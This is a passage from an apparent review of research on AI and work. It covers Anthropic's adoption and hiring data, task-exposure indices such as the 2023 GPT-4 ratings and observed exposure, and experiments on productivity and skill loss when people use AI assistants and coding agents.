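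Output per person rose too. The Korean summary describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. An engineer might start using agents because a large project is about to begin, so the project itself could account for some of the extra code.

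The third firm-level measure is the share of juniors among technical hires, which fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. Juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a company that tripled in size. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled, for example from 21 among 100 technical staff to 42 among 300.

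A growing company may want more experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. But in an internal survey from April 2026, reported by 华尔街见闻, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had cut hiring because of AI.

Anthropic sells the agents it studied. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. The company's staff also know its models exceptionally well, and much of their work is software, which is easier to check than most office work. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. To test that, other employers would need to publish the same measures, ideally starting before they adopt agents.

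## Indices of which job tasks AI can do or is doing

An exposure index estimates the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It covers every occupation, including those where few people have tried AI, whereas logs and company records cover people who already use it. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and other international bodies use such indices to describe which workers AI may affect. A high score doesn't show whether AI will help those workers or replace them, although several indices are meant to distinguish the two.

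### From task ratings to a score for a job

To build an index, researchers rate how much AI could help with each task, weight the tasks within each occupation, and add up the weighted ratings. The version that most later work relies on comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, without a drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted O\*NET tasks into three main classes:

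- E0: AI would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of the model could.

O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight. If E1 and E2 now stand for the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks in those classes, the three versions of the index are

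α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The half weight in β allows for the investment that extra software requires. Most later studies use β.

Suppose a letting agent, who rents out flats for landlords, has five tasks:

| Task | Type | Class | Weight in the index | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show flats to applicants | Core | E0 | 25% | 40% |
| Assess applicants' references | Core | E2 | 25% | 20% |
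| Write listings | Core | E1 | 25% | 10% |
| Answer tenants' emails | Supplemental | E1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Update the rent ledger | Supplemental | E2 | 12.5% | 10% |

Listings and emails give an α of 37.5%. Adding half the weight of the references and the ledger gives a β of about 56%, and adding all of it gives a ζ of 75%. Researchers often count an occupation as exposed if it scores above 50%, so letting agents are exposed under β and ζ but not under α. Weighting the tasks by working time instead lowers β to 45%, which is below that threshold.

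The real results were just as sensitive to the choice of measure. With human ratings, about 3% of US workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed under α, about 19% under β, and 49% under ζ.

### How the 2023 ratings have aged

These ratings describe the technology of early 2023. The raters assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts, so tasks that involved looking something up online usually needed extra software. Agents can now browse the web and work in office programs on their own. Yet *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) finds that policy research still builds on the 2023 scores, while newer methods get much less attention outside the research community.

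The ratings were also less certain than a published score suggests. For 81% of tasks, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time needed. But each judged that it could for only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tested newer models with a similar prompt. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks. When the models also received news articles, research abstracts and facts about the occupation, the figure fell below 1.6%, although this shows that the labels were more consistent, not that they were correct.

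Some O\*NET tasks have no single right label because they combine several activities. For example, acute care nurses set up, operate or monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters, and AI might help with the monitoring but not the setting up. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) splits O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 single activities and matches 13,275 AI applications to them. About 92% of the applications fall under 6.8% of the activities. These figures show where developers have built products, but not whether the products work or how much people use them.

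In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi re-rated O\*NET's tasks using definitions that assume an agent that can use a browser and office software. The biggest difference from the 2023 scores came from the weight on tasks that need extra software. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 50%, using the version of the new ratings that the researchers did not fit to Claude usage.

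| Weight for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new ratings imply that more or fewer workers are exposed than the old ones did, depending on the weight. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because it depends on how much an unrealised possibility should count today. This is true if the index is meant to describe what AI could do, but data can help if it is meant to predict where people will use AI. Of the five weights the team tried on the 2023 ratings, a weight of one half gave the highest correlation with Claude usage, at 0.64, compared with 0.51 for a weight of zero and 0.58 for a weight of one.

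### Why a high score has no direction

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, whether AI helps workers or displaces them. The halved-time test cannot distinguish between the two. If AI halves the time it takes to write a listing, the agency might look after more flats or employ fewer agents, depending on demand.

Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller measured automation and augmentation separately in *New Frontiers*, a study of US work from 1940 to 2018. They compared the text of patents with two descriptions of each occupation. Patents that resembled the tasks workers did counted towards automation, because the inventions might do the same work. Patents that resembled the job titles the Census Bureau lists under the occupation counted towards augmentation, because those titles reflect what the occupation produces. The Bureau adds titles as new specialties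 appear, and the study found more new titles in occupations with more augmentation. But as Eloundou and colleagues note, occupations that score high on one measure often score high on the other, so total exposure reveals little about the balance between them.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) looks at both the mean and the spread of task scores within an occupation. If nearly every task scores high, AI could take over most of the job. If some tasks score high and others low, a person still has to do the low-scoring ones, so augmentation seems more likely. The letting agent's five scores are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.37. A job with five scores of 0.6 would have the same mean but no spread, and by the ILO's reasoning it would be more open to automation. This is a sensible first guess, but it assumes that the same person keeps doing all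 the tasks. A letting agency could instead automate the paperwork and pay someone else by the hour to show flats.

Stanford University's WORKBank database also records what workers want. It uses the Human Agency Scale to compare how much human involvement 1,500 workers wanted in 844 tasks, across 104 occupations, with how much AI experts considered necessary. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts considered necessary. These answers help identify where workers might resist automation. However, employers usually decide whether to automate a task, so a worker's wish to keep it is weak evidence that the worker will.

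In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to label whether technology could substitute for workers or augment them in 18,797 tasks across 124 countries. The technology included robots and ordinary software as well as AI. Roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks, depending on the country's income, were labelled "both", meaning that substitution and augmentation were both feasible and neither clearly predominated. Among the remaining tasks, substitution was more common than augmentation in every country. Garg and colleagues tested their scores against firms' use of technology, which is a good check on exposure but doesn't show whether the technology replaced anyone. If about half of exposed tasks can go either way, rating the tasks more accurately won't determine whether the technology substitutes for workers or augments them.

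### Expert tasks and simple ones

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) focus on what remains of a job after automation. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises. They found both patterns in four decades of US data. For example, computers took over routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' pay rose while their numbers fell, and the reverse happened to inventory clerks.

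The letting agent spends 20% of working time on emails and 20% on references, so AI would free the same amount of working time by taking over either task. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, pay would rise if AI took over the emails, because the agent would spend more of the day judging applicants, and fall if AI took over the references, because the agent would spend more of it opening doors. This assumes that judging references takes more expertise than the agent's other work.

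Appel and colleagues tried a similar exercise with Claude's usage data, using years of schooling to represent expertise. They trained a model to predict from a task's description how much schooling it requires. The predicted average was 13.2 years across the US economy and 14.4 years for tasks that people brought to Claude, so removing those tasks would leave work that is less skilled on average. Travel agents, for example, would lose itinerary planning and keep tasks like collecting payments. Property managers, though, would lose routine record-keeping and keep negotiations.

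If schooling measures expertise, Autor and Thompson's framework predicts lower pay and more jobs for travel agents, and higher pay and fewer jobs for property managers. But Autor and Thompson would class some tasks that take little formal schooling as expert, such as an electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers. The exercise also assumes that workers stop doing a task once it appears in Claude's data, when many may still do it, only faster.

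### Observed exposure

People may not use AI for a task even if it could help. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore combine the 2023 β ratings with records of Claude use from August and November 2025 in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They call the result observed exposure. For each task,

score = [work uses ≥ 100] × [β ≥ 0.5] × (0.5 + 0.5 × automated share)

Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term gives fully automated use a weight of 1 and purely augmentative use a weight of 0.5. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

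Suppose only listings and emails pass the threshold of 100 uses for the letting agent, and 40% of the use for listings and 80% of the use for emails is automated. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.9. Since they take up 10% and 20% of the agent's time, observed exposure is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25, or 25%. Another occupation could also reach 25% with no automation, if its workers spend half their time on tasks for which people use Claude only as a collaborator. The index therefore combines automation and augmentation without showing how much of each went into the total.

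Observed exposure also doesn't measure how much of the work Claude does. A task meets the threshold at a hundred uses, about one in 40,000 of the records, and further use doesn't raise the score. Anthropic gives computer programmers the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Tasks that take up at least three quarters of programmers' time therefore appear often enough in Claude's data to count, but Claude could still be doing a much smaller share of the work. Data entry keyers score 67%, and 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero.

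Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, while theoretical exposure (β) is 94%. Part of this gap comes from the discount for augmentation. If half the use in these occupations is automated, the average weight is 0.75, so an observed exposure of 33% corresponds to tasks that take up 44% of working time. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for human checks may explain more of the gap. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. People also use other companies' models, which Anthropic's data omit.

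The two measures are not independent, because a task must have a β of at least 0.5 to count as observed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such a hybrid score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. The usage data do partly support the 2023 ratings, because only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks with a β of zero before Anthropic applies this condition. But among tasks that meet the condition, the ratings are barely better than chance at identifying which have enough Claude use to count. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1, where one task had enough use and the other did not. The 2023 ratings ranked the task with enough use higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would achieve 50%.

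In its survey of Claude users, Anthropic asked what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People in occupations with higher observed or theoretical exposure gave higher answers, which is some evidence that both measures are valid. Answers were generally higher than observed exposure, perhaps because the survey reached people who use AI heavily. They were lower than theoretical exposure, as expected, because doing a task alone is a stricter test than halving the time it takes.

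People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The more experienced group may know about parts of the job that a task list omits, or they may do different work under the same job title.

### Adjusting for success

In their January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues introduced "effective AI coverage", which accounts for Claude's failures. They multiply each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on it, then add up the results. If Claude succeeds at 70% of the letting agent's listings and 65% of the emails, effective coverage is (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.65) = 20%.

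This changes which occupations look most affected. Data entry workers have some of the highest effective coverage, even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, because Claude does well at the task that fills most of their day. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and writing reports take up much of their time. Microbiologists move down because, although half of their tasks appear in the data, their most time-consuming one, research with laboratory equipment, does not.

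Claude itself judges whether each conversation succeeded, and users choose which tasks to bring to it. If they avoid requests that they expect to fail, the success rates are higher than they would be across all of the occupation's work. A successful conversation may also save no time at work. For example, Appel and colleagues note that a conversation matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture may not shorten any lecture.

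### How far the indices agree

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven models of exposure, including their own, and found that they differed markedly. In all the models published since 2020, however, better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. Steele and Cruz averaged five of the models to give career advisers a steadier figure. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models but not errors they share, and observed exposure carries over any mistakes in the 2023 ratings used to rule tasks out.

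Indices agree more about how occupations rank than about how exposed they are. Across 756 occupations, the rank correlation between the 2023 β scores and observed exposure is 0.70. Mouchel and colleagues' usage-fitted version of the 2026 ratings has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores, but its average exposure is 0.245, compared with 0.345 in 2023. Anthropic reports that changing the weights and thresholds barely affects the ranking of occupations by observed exposure. Claims that one occupation is more exposed than another are therefore safer than claims about how many workers are exposed.

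Scores for particular jobs can change a lot even when the overall ranking is stable. In the usage-fitted version, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. A retraining programme that switched from the old scores to the new ones would therefore prioritise paralegals over court reporters, rather than the reverse.

Rankings also differ between countries. Garg and colleagues found a median rank correlation with the United States of 0.95 in high-income countries but 0.76 in low-income ones. In low-income countries, about 43% of tasks were exposed under US conditions but not under local ones. For example, a clerk's filing may be easy to automate in an office with digital records but hard in one with paper files. Researchers who apply a US index abroad will therefore often overstate exposure.

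### When AI does several steps in a row

Every index that adds up tasks treats them as separate, but a task that AI can't speed up may limit the benefit from those it can. Appel and colleagues estimated that AI use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth if the gains on each task add up. The estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points if the tasks within a job depend on one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. They also cite Gans and Goldfarb's argument that, until AI can do a whole job, automating part of it can raise workers' income by making the remaining human tasks more valuable.

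Demirer and colleagues show that the order of tasks matters too. In their model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps. A firm can group consecutive steps into a chain, where AI's output passes straight from one step to the next and a person checks only the last step's output. The last step is augmented because a person is involved in it, and the earlier steps are automated.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, and AI can do three of them, with a 90% chance of success on each. A check takes a person 20 minutes, the AI starts again after a failure, and we count the AI's running time as zero. If the person checks a single step, the expected checking time is 20 / 0.9, or about 22 minutes. If the AI does three steps in a row and the person checks only the final result, it is 20 / 0.9³, or about 27 minutes.

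| | AI's steps are 2, 3 and 4 | AI's steps are 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps exposed | 60% | 60% |
| Steps automated | 2 | 0 |
| Steps augmented | 1 | 3 |
| Human time per product | 147 minutes | 187 minutes |

Both jobs have the same exposure, but only one contains any automation as Demirer and colleagues define it. When the steps AI does are scattered through a job, a person has to check each result before doing the next step by hand.

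Chains can even include steps that people do better. Suppose step 3 takes a person 15 minutes, less than the 22 minutes needed to check AI's work on it. If each step were considered separately, the person would do step 3. But then steps 2 and 4 would each need their own check, and the three steps would take about 59 minutes of human time, compared with 27 if AI did all three.

Small improvements in AI can also suddenly change how much of its work a firm checks. Suppose again that every step takes an hour. Checking each of the three steps separately takes the least time when AI's success rate per step is between about 33% and 50%. Above 50%, the firm saves time by leaving one step unchecked, and above about 62%, by leaving two unchecked. An index that counts the three steps as exposed would stay at 60%, even though the work had gone from fully supervised to mostly unsupervised.

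Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in Anthropic's usage data and found that steps done with AI were next to each other much more often than expected by chance. Neighbouring steps tend to be alike, which alone could explain this, so the researchers also compared similar steps in different workflows and found that a step was more likely to involve AI if its neighbours did. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer steps.

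O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it and repeated the tests on business processes that practitioners had put in order. The results held for both orderings. But the usage data are totals for each task across many users, so they can't show whether anyone ran neighbouring steps as a single chain or checked the output between them.

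## Experiments on people with AI and after it is taken away

Researchers need experiments to find out how well people would have done without AI and how they would manage if they lost it, because usage logs and exposure indices don't show either.

### Better than the person, or better than both

An ideal experiment would measure how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, how well they do it together, and how well the people do it alone again after working with the AI for a period. Most experiments include only two or three of these conditions, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

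| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Person and AI together, against the person alone | Does AI improve the person's output? |
| Person and AI together, against the better of the two alone | Is the combination better than using only one of them? |
| Former AI users working alone, against people who never had AI | Has using AI changed what the person can do? |

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a gain on the first comparison "human augmentation" and a gain on the second "human-AI synergy". Its "augmentation" refers to results, whereas Anthropic's refers to the form of a conversation. If someone pastes a question into a chatbot and submits the answer unread, Anthropic would call it automation, but under the paper's definition it is augmentation as long as the answer is better than what the person would have written.

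One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so the combination did better than either alone, which is called synergy.

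The third comparison needs a group that never had AI, because people improve with practice. Suppose trainees who use AI for a month go from 50 to 60 on a test they take alone, while trainees without it go from 50 to 70. The AI users improved, but they scored ten points lower than they would have without AI.

### When a person makes the AI worse

Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on AI that was not generative. They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

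The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and the researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a better AI makes synergy harder to achieve. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A person then reviews its answers, correcting a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoiling a share *s* of the right ones, so that

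accuracy together = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong raises the accuracy of a 73% accurate AI to about 80%, but lowers that of a 95% accurate AI to about 92%. The reviewer's skill and habits are the same in both cases, so a classifier run on the conversations would detect no difference, but with the better AI an employer has a reason to remove the reviewer. The better AI's remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, so the reviewer would correct a smaller share of them.

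Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) now use AI agents to find and read new experiments and update their earlier analysis. *AutoAnalysis* reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, this time all on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. They did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory.

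The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 results, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the results can't show whether the person added anything. The 171 may be unusual, since researchers can test AI alone only on tasks it can do alone. The analysis excludes work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and peer review delays results on new models. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

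A negative average also isn't enough to justify removing people from the work. The average reflects only what the experimenters measured, such as accuracy, and the law may require a person to be accountable for the decision.

### Output in real jobs

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing those who had it with those still waiting for it. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant had learned from successful conversations, so it could pass on the habits of the best staff, who had the least to gain from its suggestions.

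The main weakness of this design is that the employer decided who got the tool first. If early teams were already improving faster than late ones, some of the 15% would be due to that difference rather than to the AI.

A rise in the number of issues resolved may not mean that more customers had their problems solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but just as many customers got back in touch within three days, which suggests that the solutions were no better. The AI also disrupted the work of top performers.

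By contrast, AI slowed experienced programmers in a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, so a survey of them would have shown a large gain.

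The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code extremely well. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, who completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. The gains were larger for less experienced developers, as in customer support.

### Developers who won't work without AI

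From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to reduce completion time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

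Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so it saves 31 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 10% instead of 31%.

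METR also found that agents made it harder to record time, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, since pay fell from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but that would make the refusals worse.

These refusals are weak evidence that developers have lost their skills, because developers may be able to do a job without AI and still not want to. One said they avoided submitting jobs that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

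In other experiments, some participants agree to work without AI and then use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the no-AI group did this in the first pilot and about 25% in the second, despite explicit warnings. If 35% of a comparison group gets the full effect of AI, the measured effect is only 65% of the true one. Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could watch screen recordings.

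### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People given the same AI in an experiment can use it very differently. MIT Sloan describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues in which 244 junior associates and consultants at the consulting firm BCG each had to recommend one of a fictional company's three brands, with help from GPT-4.

AllMind's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* describes three ways of working with AI. "Self-automators" (27%) handed the problem over to the AI. "Cyborgs" (60%) went back and forth with it throughout. "Centaurs" (14%) used their own expertise to direct it and kept tight control of each exchange.

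Centaurs were the most accurate, and self-automators were the fastest. Fortune (2026) reports that centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive recommendations than self-automators. But some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. The researchers concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field and cyborgs got better at using AI, while self-automators did neither.

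The consultants chose how to work, so it is hard to tell whether their choices caused the results. Someone who already understood the problem could more easily direct the AI, and would probably have been more accurate anyway. There were also only around 34 centaurs.

Anthropic's labels might not distinguish self-automators from centaurs. A self-automator's chat would probably be labeled directive and a cyborg's task iteration. But a centaur who wants one calculation might ask for it and leave with the answer, which would also be labeled directive. The automation share could therefore include both the most accurate consultants and those who delegated everything.

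### Learning while AI helps

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of an AI tutor in a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 across about 50 classes, with four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. A third group had only textbooks and notes.

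GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it, which would lower a class average of 60 to about 50. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but it didn't raise later scores either, despite the much bigger gain in practice.

This is strong evidence that the design of an AI tool affects what people learn, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got which version. However, it comes from four sessions at one school. The students were also learning new material, so it doesn't show what happens to a skill that someone already has.

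In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants unfamiliar data science tasks that GPT-4 could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the comparison group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. On technical questions afterwards, without ChatGPT, they did neither better nor worse than the comparison group. The researchers compare the AI to an exoskeleton because it improved the consultants' performance only while they were using it.

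The consultants with ChatGPT were also worse afterwards at guessing which problems it could solve, which matters if their job is to supervise it. But only 487 of the 986 consultants in the trial submitted any work, so the comparison would be biased if weaker consultants gave up more often in one group than in the other.

Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them with something new. They gave 52 developers 35 minutes to complete two tasks in Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

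The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them. AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be slight or very large. People took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much they would remember a month later.

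Screen recordings showed how 24 of the people with AI had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
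| Got the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored 33% on average, and the 12 in the last three scored 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. Those who relied on AI for debugging worked the longest and learned the least. Their conversations resemble feedback loops, so this result slightly supports Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops as automation.

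These groups are tiny. The trial did not assign people to them, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classes the patterns of use as observed, not randomised. Curious people, for example, may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on arithmetic, reading comprehension and similar tasks. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost the AI did worse than those who had never had it, and they gave up more often. Ten minutes is too short for people to lose the ability to do arithmetic, and the researchers think they had come to expect immediate answers. That effect might wear off as quickly as it appeared.

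Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports on a much longer trial, which David Autor and six co-authors ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. A random two-thirds got an AI drafting tool. After 90 days, access to the tool raised the quality of their drafts by 0.38 standard deviations. When the researchers removed it and tested the lawyers' own judgement, those with at least seven years' experience had improved on average, but the juniors had not.

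The juniors drafted better patents while they had the tool, but they did not become better patent lawyers. The graders didn't know who had used AI, which makes the result on drafts more credible. Google built the tool, ran the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors, and the law firms draft patents for Google.

### Trials with agents

Researchers have been slow to move their experiments from chatbots to agents. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* described every study in its review of the productivity literature as a test of code completion or conversational tools.

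Two months later, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what people understand after an agent has written their code. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers chose this comparison partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce.

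The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Finally, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group started this task with better code but did not do clearly better on it.

After adjusting for the quality of the first website, Balepur and colleagues report that the agent group did worse than the chatbot group at adding features. They take this as a sign that poor understanding cancelled out the advantage of better code. But the adjustment may be unfair to the agent group. Almost everyone built a good website with the agent, while with the chatbot, good programmers built better websites than weak programmers did. The adjustment therefore compares the stronger chatbot users with more ordinary agent users whose websites were equally good.

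The trial also provides some evidence about approval settings, which researchers use to measure delegation in logs. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. The first group had only seven students and the second had six, and the first group already knew more about web programming before the trial.

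The students were not professionals, and their agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old. They realised that they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway. People don't always notice such drawbacks. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 novice programmers read code with and without AI. With AI, they responded 11.2% more slowly to a signal used to measure mental workload, yet reported no extra effort. They also understood the code no better, although most scores were too close to the maximum to show an improvement.

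Two larger experiments had conflicting results on whether using AI always reduces people's understanding. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites a trial by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. They completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but their median score on questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%.

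By contrast, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of immediate understanding among 673 German IT apprentices. AI raised the apprentices' performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. One possible reason for the difference is that people learn little from struggling with tasks they can't do at all, so AI had less learning to displace. Like Shen and Tamkin, Brosch and colleagues tested understanding straight away, so their result doesn't show what the apprentices could do alone months later.

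### Losing a skill

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that AI-driven deskilling may already be happening in medicine, computer science and other fields. Strictly, deskilling means losing a skill, but most of the experiments show people failing to gain one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

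In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in a colonoscopy done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

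The study was not randomised, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest. The share of high-risk patients would then have to drop from 42% to 12% to explain the whole fall without any loss of skill. Such a large change seems unlikely, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But a smaller change could explain part of the fall.

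The Hospitalist adds that the rate fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts. It also reports that, among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient before and 0.28 after. Multiplying these averages by the overall detection rates gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. If doctors did lose some skill, they seem to have lost it mainly in finding less serious growths.

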